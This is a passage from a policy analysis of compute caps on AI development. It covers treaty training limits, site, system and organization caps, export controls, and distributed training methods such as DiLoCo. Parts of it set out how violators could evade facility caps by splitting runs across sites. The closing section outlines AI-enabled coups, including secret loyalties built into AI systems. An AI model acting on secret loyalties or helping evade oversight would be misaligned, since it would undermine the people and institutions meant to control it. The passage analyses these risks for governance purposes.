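**minimum time = forbidden FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s of the site × utilization)**

Scher and colleagues use it to justify their limit of 16 H100s. They assume 8-bit training at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 50 percent utilization, and their treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP:

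10^24 ÷ (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both cap training at 10^27 FLOP, and each also sets a limit in FLOP/s. A site running at 10^19 FLOP/s would take 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach the training cap, while one running at 10^20 FLOP/s would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The last two figures assume every chip runs at full speed. At 50 percent utilization they double, to 6.3 years and 231 days. A minimum should assume the best utilization a violator could manage, so the two years for 16 H100s somewhat overstates it. The absolute minimum is one year, though real runs don't get near it.

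How long the cap must make a training run last depends on how quickly others would notice the run and act. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would update their registers of clusters every 90 days. A 116-day run could start just after one update and finish less than a month after the next. A two-year run would span eight updates and leave time for a tip-off, an inspection and a dispute over the inspectors' findings.

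*AI Breakout Time*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2026, bases the whole agreement on time. The agreement is modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The essay proposes that a skilled, well-funded team should always need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. One year might be enough for slow human institutions to respond, but the essay proposes a longer period because AI progress is hard to predict and an estimate of three years could turn out to be one.

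The essay also notes that the simple formula omits the violator's starting point. Existing models speed up work on their successors, so a team with a strong model and few chips may be as close to danger as a team with a weaker model and twice as many chips. Tighter limits on chips can therefore make up for permitting a stronger model. The author's instinct is still that governments should destroy the parameters of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, because a pause that permitted GPT-6 would leave less room for error.

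The treaty sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, and the same 16 H100s could reach it in 72 days. The two-year figure applies only to training a new model from scratch, which a violator would have little reason to do when strong models are free to download.

Algorithmic progress shortens the time further. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a violator could wait a year for better methods and then train for eight months, finishing four months sooner than if it had started at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the cluster size that governments have to monitor would shrink at the same rate. Their threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second.

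### What the FLOP/s limits apply to

The 116 days would hold only if Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applied to a site, but it applies to "the compute rate of AI model outputs". His appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, defines this rate as the compute used to produce an output, divided by the time since the previous output. For a model that runs steadily, the rate roughly equals the speed of the cluster running it. The limit therefore covers a working AI system, including any other networks and software connected to it.

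Such a rule restricts how fast one system can run, but not how fast a company can train the next one. A site with a million H100s could do 10^27 operations in 12 days at full speed without breaching it. Aguirre does have a rule for sites, but it is a trigger rather than a cap. Once a fast-linked cluster reaches 10^18 FLOP/s, its chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working.

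It is less clear whether the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* applies to sites or to systems. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit on processing speed, with a licensing level at 10^17, and put Aguirre's 10^20 in the same row, but their table doesn't distinguish limits on sites from limits on systems. Dividing either of the plan's FLOP levels by the matching speed gives 3.2 years, as one would expect of a rule designed to slow training down. This is only weak evidence that the limit applies to sites, because Aguirre's two pairs also give matching times, 116 days each, and his speed limit isn't about sites.

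At 16-bit precision, 10^19 FLOP/s is the combined speed of about 10,000 H100s. The table shows that speed applied in three ways to different arrangements of 50,000 chips.

| Arrangement of 50,000 H100s | Limit on each site | Limit on each running system | Limit on each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, five equal sites, a separate AI system at each | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| One company, five equal sites, all running one system | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
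| One company, one site, five separate systems of equal size | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Five companies sharing one site, each with its own 10,000 chips and system | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

A site limit does little about the accumulation of power, since a company can comply by building more sites. It also restricts the harmless case in the last row, where five unrelated companies rent space in the same building. A system limit applies regardless of where the hardware is or who owns it, but somebody has to decide where one system ends. Ten thousand copies of a model that answer separate customers are presumably separate systems. If the same copies divide up a research project and read each other's results, they would probably count as one system under Aguirre's definition.

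### A ceiling for unmonitored clusters

The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to clusters that exist without inspection, and the treaty sets no maximum size for inspected facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten state the general principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into a facility that they have declared and opened to inspectors.

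The treaty would even concentrate chips in fewer places. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could require it to merge them. Scher and colleagues want a few large sites because these are easier to monitor and disable, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. An absolute ceiling on facility size would make monitoring and disabling harder by spreading the same chips over more sites.

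An absolute ceiling would also be far more expensive. A ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s would force every leading data center to close or shrink, including those that only serve finished models to customers. Under the treaty, these data centers could keep serving existing models while inspectors checked that nobody was using the chips for banned training.

In return, an absolute ceiling protects against open defiance. A government that expelled the inspectors would keep its chips, and at 50 percent utilization a site with 100,000 H100s could then complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 231 days. A site limited to 10,000 would take more than six years, unless the government joined several sites together. Scher and colleagues recognize that leaving large stocks of chips in place may make the time to a breakout too short. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend it to a decade or more.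 They chose the more permissive arrangement as a compromise, and rely on other countries being willing to intervene.

The number 16 is also a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would own enough to be affected. A higher number would let violators compute faster, while a lower one would require governments to find even smaller clusters, and finding clusters is already the hardest part of the plan. The drafters say they might have to reduce the number to eight. Governments would also have to make reasonable efforts to track sales of more than one H100-equivalent, because a buyer could otherwise assemble a larger cluster from chips bought separately.

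When the proposal appeared online, one reader objected that a cap of 16 H100s seemed a bit too low. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match one. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought that keeping violators about 50 years from the frontier would be enough, and that a cap of 64 H100s would do this even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

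The authors replied that most of the disagreement came from their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of the compute in the runs the reader had in mind. They also pointed out that 8-bit training would double the speed of each chip. With both corrections, 64 H100s would reach the ceiling in six months. The allowance for algorithmic progress also looks too small, because at the usual rate of threefold a year, algorithms improve tenfold in about two years.

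The case for a facility cap of 16 chips depends almost entirely on the case for capping training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who thinks 10^27 FLOP is the right limit has no reason to worry about a facility with 64 chips.

### The American limit on links between chips

The United States has tried an interconnect limit, though it applied to exported chips and not to sites. From October 2022, the Commerce Department required a license to sell China any AI chip that scored at least 4,800 on total processing performance and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

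The aim was to restrict the large clusters used for training while still allowing exports of less threatening chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a legally exportable A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second and its arithmetic speed unchanged. It later made the same changes to the H100, whose links carry 900 gigabytes per second, to produce the H800, which was also legal to export. Even the reduced speed of 400 gigabytes per second, or 3,200 gigabits per second, was 32 times the networking speed in Biden's definition of a cluster, although that definition concerned links between machines and these links connected neighboring chips.

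In October 2023 the department dropped the bandwidth condition. Nvidia's A800 and H800 had shown that a manufacturer could meet it without giving up the speed that made the chips valuable. Under the new rule, any chip that scored 4,800 or more required a license, however slow its links were. A second test, based on performance per unit of chip area, covered less powerful chips that a buyer might combine to get around the first. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800. The government loosened the policy on January 13, 2026, when it moved exports to China of the H200, a successor to the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

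Chinese companies had bought many H800s by the time the chip was off the market. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of them. It reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the run, or 57 days on the whole cluster, not counting earlier experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly 30 percent of its 16-bit peak. Utilization was actually lower, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.

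DeepSeek's engineers had designed V3 and its software around the links. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and they restricted each token to parts stored on at most four machines. They also had the chips send data while calculating, to reduce waiting. This took skill and may have reduced efficiency somewhat, but the run still finished in two months.

The episode is good evidence against a bandwidth limit of 400 or 600 gigabytes per second, but weaker evidence against bandwidth limits in general, because nobody tried a much lower one. It also shows that a small site can matter. DeepSeek's cluster had a 16-bit peak of about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a fifth of what a site limit of 10^19 would allow, yet it produced a model with three times the training compute that Scher and colleagues would permit.

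## Training spread over many facilities

A cap on one facility slows a training run only if the run has to fit inside that facility. For years runs largely had to, because the chips exchanged so much data that splitting them between cities would have left them all waiting for data. Since 2023, engineers have developed methods that remove much of the need to keep a run at one site, and companies that run short of power at one site have good reason to use them.

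### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. Groups of chips each hold an identical copy of the model, and at each step every group processes part of a batch of text. Each group then calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every parameter. The groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. A gradient is about as large as the model, and a run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

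Chips inside a server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data center exchange tens of gigabytes per second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the startup Pluralis Research. A good home connection uploads a few hundred megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers. *Agora* estimates that one exchange of gradients over such a connection would take tens of minutes for a model with billions of parameters, while a whole training step in a data center takes less than a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is trained in the ordinary way over typical home connections of 60 megabits per second. Each of the 235,000 steps would take eight days, and the whole run 5,000 years.

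Ordinary training also makes every chip wait for the slowest one. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Using more chips, or placing them farther apart, makes interruptions more frequent.

### How low-communication training works

In low-communication training, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites merge their changes. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. One round goes as follows:

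1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for about 500 steps, using only its fast internal links.
3. Each site compares its new parameters with the old ones to get its total change.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared model. It has momentum, so a parameter that moved the same way in earlier rounds moves further.
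6. Every site copies the updated model and starts the next round.

If a parameter starts the round at 1.00 and two sites finish with 1.30 and 1.10, their changes are 0.30 and 0.10. The average change is 0.20, so without momentum the shared value becomes 1.20.

Sites send less data because they exchange updates only once every 500 steps. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has a 20-gigabyte gradient. In ordinary training, each site sends the gradient at every step, so 100,000 steps would require it to send 2 million gigabytes, which takes 185 days on a link of one gigabit per second. With a merge every 500 steps, it sends 4,000 gigabytes, which takes nine hours.

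In the original experiments, the copies stayed close enough over 500 steps for their average to be useful. Eight workers training a model of 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), while ordinary training with the same compute and data reached 15.30. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. However, these were tiny models, with at most 400 million parameters.

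Later work on larger models did find that spreading training over several sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI interprets *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) as showing that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as a run at one site. Under a per-run cap, the extra operations would use up part of the developer's allowance.

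Newer versions of DiLoCo reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, and rounds the changes to four bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also removed the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program merges changes from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that fails can catch up later. The method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight separate groups kept 88 percent of the cluster's time productive, against 58 percent for a single group. A company might therefore adopt the method for its reliability alone.

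### One company with several data centers

A large company has little need for DiLoCo, because it can connect its own sites with dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5, one of the leading models of 2025, across several nearby data center buildings. Google has not published the model's size or the FLOP used to train it, but the example shows that a frontier run need not fit in one building. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

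Epoch AI also designed a much larger hypothetical network of 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total and complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, then the largest known run. They would synchronize after every batch, as in ordinary training. Each batch would take almost five seconds to process and less than a quarter of a second to synchronize, so the run would be at most 5 percent slower than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Nobody has built this, and Epoch AI acknowledges that permits and engineering would be harder than at one campus. But even if its estimates of the delay and network cost are much too low,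 distance would not be a serious obstacle.

Slower links have worked too, though only for much smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronization. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for conventional training. If Google used as much data per parameter as in its 9-billion-parameter tests, the four-region run took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of Grok 4's total. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a system that can train a 107-billion-parameter model on clusters joined at only one gigabit per second. It ran 357 times faster than ordinary synchronization, but mostly because ordinary training is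 so slow on such a link.

Companies are moving toward training across several sites because a single site can supply only so much electricity. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster behind Meta's Muse models as gigawatt-scale, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes how difficult it is to get five gigawatts in one place. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by November 2026, limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect the sites. Smaller firms can buy the equipment too. The networking company DriveNets says it has linked distant data centers into one cluster for the cloud provider WhiteFiber (Telecompaper, *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber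 to deploy logical AI supercluster*).

Under a facility cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, one site running at 40 percent utilization would need four years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. Fifteen sites joined by fast fiber would need about 100 days. With slow links and the losses that Epoch AI extrapolates for DiLoCo, it would take about 28 sites to finish in the same time. The cap would therefore inconvenience a company that can afford 150,000 chips, but it wouldn't prevent the run.

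### Scattered groups on the public internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a technical governance paper, treats training by many independent owners separately from training across one company's clusters. Independent participants have slow connections and unequal chips, and they join and leave at different times. The table compares three of the best-documented runs of this kind, with training FLOP calculated from parameter and token counts.

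| Run | Model and data | Training FLOP | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at once, usually with eight B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
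| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 over 40 days, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of a centralized H100 system |

The efficiency figures measure different things. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are the share of time the chips spent computing instead of exchanging data, and they leave out any loss from merging less often. The figure for Pluralis-8B compares the tokens processed per unit of available computing power with the same measure for a conventional cluster.

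*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes what it calls the largest collaborative run of this kind. In each round, every participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model. It sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits, and saved the rest for later rounds. This reduced each upload from 288 gigabytes to about two. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers in 2023 on almost twice as much data. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3).

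The method therefore works, but in March 2026 it produced a model roughly as good as one from 2023. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The gap to the best models may be smaller than that suggests, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is only about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute. But matching them would also require Anthropic's training methods, which are secret.

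Other systems try to use cheaper hardware. Covenant's participants each had to hold the entire model, while Avraham and colleagues divided Pluralis-8B into seven stages and gave each participant only one. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Each GPU trained only some of the model's specialized parts.

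How much compute such groups can assemble is a harder question. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the frontier. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that their pace will last and thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, enough for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. An AI network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's computers, about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin may be the better guide to a project like Covenant, because both reward participants through a blockchain, but Bitcoin had a long time to grow.

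### Does this defeat compute thresholds?

In autumn 2024, AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that developers could hide the true size of a training run by dividing its 10^26 operations among many facilities. He had in mind proposals to make data centers identify customers who used enough compute to train a large model. He wrote that people could learn from such a rule exactly how to avoid it, since a developer could stay below the threshold at every facility. Three or four sites might be enough. He didn't expect OpenAI or its main rivals to do this, but he worried that someone else might.

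Ball acknowledged that it was unclear whether a run could cross data centers with different owners, how far apart they could be, or whether it could use different kinds of chips. Results since then have mostly supported his position. Covenant's participants owned their own chips, Google's four sites were in different regions, and Google has mixed two generations of its processors in one run without losing quality. These runs all used less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, so his doubts about frontier scale are still reasonable for runs across independent owners.

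His argument is strongest against a rule that applies to each facility separately. A threshold on a model's total training compute stays the same wherever the operations take place. A developer who divides 10^26 FLOP among four sites has still broken a per-run cap set below that level, although the division changes how easily a regulator can find out.

Spreading the largest runs over many facilities doesn't make them much harder to track. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 145,000 H100s whether they are in one place or fifty. They would cost about $4.5 billion at 2025 prices, and few organizations can buy that many. Epoch AI considers compute relatively easy to track even when it is spread over many large data centers, so long as a handful of companies own them and connect them with dedicated fiber. A regulator could add up the operations at all of a company's sites to enforce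 a per-run cap, or count all of its chips to enforce a per-entity cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets many data centers act as one.

This reply is weaker for lower caps. Covenant-72B was trained on around 160 chips and used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow. Many owners have that many chips, and they are hard to find. Epoch AI itself concludes that training over the internet limits which models regulation can cover, at least where enforcement depends on large data centers.

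### Companies, states and volunteers

A facility cap would barely constrain a large company, because it could split a training run across several sites. The company would have to pay for fiber, get more permits and accept a slightly slower run, but it may want several sites anyway to get enough electricity. A regulator could close this loophole by treating all connected sites as one facility, as the draft treaty does when they work on the same job. But the cap would then limit the run or the company's pool of chips, and the size of each building would hardly matter.

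A state can do whatever a company can, and can also order several companies to pool their sites. An absolute ceiling on site size therefore gives much less protection than intended against a government that expels inspectors. One site of 10,000 H100s would need six years for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Ten such sites would need about eight months on fast fiber, or roughly a year with slow links and DiLoCo. Until the inspectors leave, smaller sites still make a large run harder to organize, and inspectors could look for the fiber. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state cheating in secret would probably spread the work widely. They think sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. They also suggest limiting the data that can leave each group of chips, so that text gets through but gradients do not. Better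 gradient compression makes that limit harder to set.

A shortage of chips limits volunteer projects far more than any cap on a site would. A home computer is below every proposed cap, and most Covenant participants would have been far below a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would catch them, since a participant's eight B200s are slightly faster than that. While such projects recruit in public, a government could look for participants by starting with the organizers. Covenant's participants registered on a blockchain, and Pluralis runs a service that admits each newcomer to the run. A group that recruited privately would be much harder to find, though it would also have trouble attracting enough chips.

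## A cap on the total compute one organization holds

A per-organization cap counts every chip that one organization has, so splitting a training run among fifteen sites does not get around it. Chips used for experiments and inference count too, so this is the only one of the three designs that limits how many copies of a finished model a company can run. But regulators have to decide which companies make up one organization and which chips it holds.

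### Absolute limits and shares

The cap can be an absolute number, such as one million H100-equivalents, or a share, such as 10 percent of the AI chips in a country or the world.

An absolute cap limits a company to a smaller share of the world's AI compute each year as the total grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. A company with one million at the end of that year had 5 percent. If the tripling continues, one million will be less than 2 percent at the end of 2026 and about half a percent a year later. A country that imposed such a cap only on its own companies would give foreign rivals a growing advantage.

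A cap set as a share of the world's compute rises with the total, so it is better suited than a fixed cap to preventing the accumulation of power. A worldwide cap of 10 percent would guarantee at least ten separate holders. It would not stop the largest training run from growing, because the amount each organization could hold would grow with the total.

Shares are also hard to calculate because the result depends on which chips are counted. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take months to reach a data center and start running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, which was 9 percent of the chips sold but 11 to 15 percent of the chips in operation. It would have complied with a 10 percent cap based on chips sold and exceeded one based on chips in operation. A company could also exceed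 a share cap without buying any chips if its competitors retired their old ones.

National shares give odder results. Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, so a Chinese company with 1 percent of the world total has almost a fifth of that. The owner of a country's only data center has a 100 percent national share, even if the data center is small.

### Owned, controlled or used

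Ownership is the easiest kind of holding to look up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The figure for the Chinese share excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

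OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in these figures because they own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A cap on ownership alone would restrict the companies they rent from but leave both of them free to rent more chips.

A cap on use counts the chips that do an organization's work, whoever owns them. The table compares the two rules at a cap of one million H100-equivalents. All figures are for the end of 2025, and those for use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

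| Company | Owns (millions) | Its AI laboratory uses (millions, with 90% range) | Cap on chips owned | Cap on chips the laboratory uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Over | Over |
| Meta | About 2.3 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Over | Too close to tell |
| OpenAI | Very few | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Under | Over |
| Anthropic | Very few | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Under | Probably over |
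| SpaceXAI | Most of what it uses | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Under | Under |

These numbers are already out of date. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each increase their computing power about fourfold in 2026, which would give OpenAI about seven million H100-equivalents by the end of the year and Anthropic almost five million.

The laboratory figures also leave out much of the compute that Google and Meta use internally. Both companies run large recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with search, advertising and other internal work. A per-entity cap has to include the chips used for this other work, since a company could move them from advertising to its laboratory without buying any more.

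Cloud companies are the hardest case for any definition. Suppose a provider owns five million chips, rents out four million and uses the other million. How many it controls depends on the contracts. During a lease, the provider has no right to run its own work on the tenant's chips, but it still has the building and can switch off the power, and the lease will end. Use can also change hands quickly. In the spring of 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal transferred the use of those chips from one laboratory to a rival, but it would not have changed either company's total under a cap on ownership.

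The cautious rule is to count rented chips toward both the owner and the tenant, but under a cap of one million, Google would have to sell most of its data centers even if it only rented them out. A milder rule would count a rented chip toward the owner only if the owner could take it back at short notice. Cloud companies would then write contracts that ruled this out, and regulators would have to guess whether those contracts would hold in an emergency, when they would matter most.

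Cloud companies also run other people's models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on its own chips, and OpenAI gets part of the revenue but does not operate the machines. Epoch AI estimates that including those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent. There is a good case for leaving them out, because OpenAI could not switch them to a training run. They would still count toward Microsoft's total.

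Rental also creates a timing problem. If the cap applied to a company's average over a year, the company could rent four million chips for three months and none for the other nine, and average one million. A cap that applies at every moment prevents this.

### Subsidiaries, joint ventures and governments

A company capped at one million chips could get around the cap by setting up five subsidiaries and giving each 900,000. American export law already deals with a version of this tactic through rules based on a company's ultimate parent. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located.

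A cap would need the same rule, along with a test of who counts as a parent. The simplest test is majority ownership. It would treat Anthropic as independent of Amazon and Google, which are investors in Anthropic and its main chip suppliers. That is reasonable as long as neither can tell Anthropic what to do. But a minority shareholder that can cut off a company's chips may have more influence over it than a majority shareholder that only collects dividends, so regulators would probably have to look at contracts as well as shares.

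Joint ventures are common because data centers cost so much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some of xAI's data centers have outside co-owners and that Meta's Hyperion data center will too, often through a company that exists only to own the site. Epoch AI generally counts such chips toward the technology company and says it applies no strict legal criteria, but a law would need them. If outside investors owned 80 percent of a site with 500,000 chips and one company used all of them, dividing the chips by shareholding would give that company only 100,000. Counting the chips it can use would give the full 500,000, which is a much better measure of what it can do.

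These tests work badly for governments. A government may own few AI chips but can rent more, and in an emergency it may be able to requisition them. If every chip within its legal reach counted, the United States would exceed any plausible cap, since five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. If only the chips it owned or rented counted, the total would omit those it could requisition. An ultimate-parent rule would also combine all of a country's state-owned companies into one organization. A legislature could cap its own agencies, but it is hard to see which domestic regulator would enforce the cap against an army. Governments would probably exempt themselves, so the cap would not cover the organizations most able to seize other organizations' chips.

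Roughly this definition would handle the cases involving companies: an organization holds a chip if it, or any company under common control with it, owns the chip, rents it, or can decide what runs on it. Some chips would then have two holders, so the holdings of all organizations would add up to more than the world's total. A cap set as a share of that total would have to allow for this.

### What a million chips can do

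Suppose an organization holds exactly one million H100-equivalents, and each performs 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If it uses them all for training, at 40 percent utilization, then in a year of 3.16 × 10^7 seconds they perform:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

This is enough for about 126 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 25 runs the size of Grok 4's. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double the number of runs on actual H100s. The result would differ for other chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts them to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, and they may compare differently with H100s at 16-bit.

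For inference, utilization is usually lower, because a chip that is writing text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Assume 10 percent. Assume also a model with 10^11 active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token. Each token then takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, and at 50 tokens a second per copy the chips can run:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10^11 × 50) = 10^7 copies

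That is ten million copies, or ten per chip. The calculation ignores the computation needed to read long documents and assumes that the copies fit in memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes one byte and the model has no inactive parameters, the model fills 100 gigabytes, which leaves about 7 gigabytes for each of the 80 copies' working data. Long tasks would need more, and a model with many inactive parameters would leave less, so ten million is a generous estimate.

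Each copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. Ten million copies could therefore work as many hours as about 44 million employees. How much they would accomplish depends on the model and on whether the work can be divided among so many copies.

An organization can't do all of this at once. If it uses half of its chips for training and half for inference, it can do 63 training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year and run five million copies. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about equally between inference and research and development in 2025. If half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of that year ran at 40 percent utilization for a year, they would perform 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, or 22 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

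Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments instead of final training runs, and found the same pattern at other laboratories. A per-organization cap, unlike a per-run cap, counts all of those experiments, so it can slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training of larger models.

Whether a cap on total compute would limit research depends on what a company gives up to stay under it. The company could turn away customers and keep every experiment. It couldn't do this for long if customers were paying for the chips, but a rich parent company or a government might accept the loss. Only a cap on the compute allocated to research would be certain to limit research.

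### From compute to power

The argument that a large stock of compute gives its holder dangerous power has five steps:

1. AI systems can do, or will soon be able to do, most of the work for which organizations now need people.
2. The more compute an organization has, the more of this work it can get done.
3. Rulers and companies have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse to give it.
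4. An organization with enough compute can replace those people, and their refusal no longer stops it.
5. The organization can also use its compute to improve its AI faster than others can, so that an early lead grows.

If all five are right, a limit on compute keeps every organization dependent on people outside its control.

People who seize power have needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running, and coups have failed when too many of these people refused to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that military robots and AI officials could remove this check. They describe three ways this might happen: a head of state could openly make the government's AI systems loyal to himself, somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on, or a small group could have exclusive access to AI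 far more capable than anyone else's.

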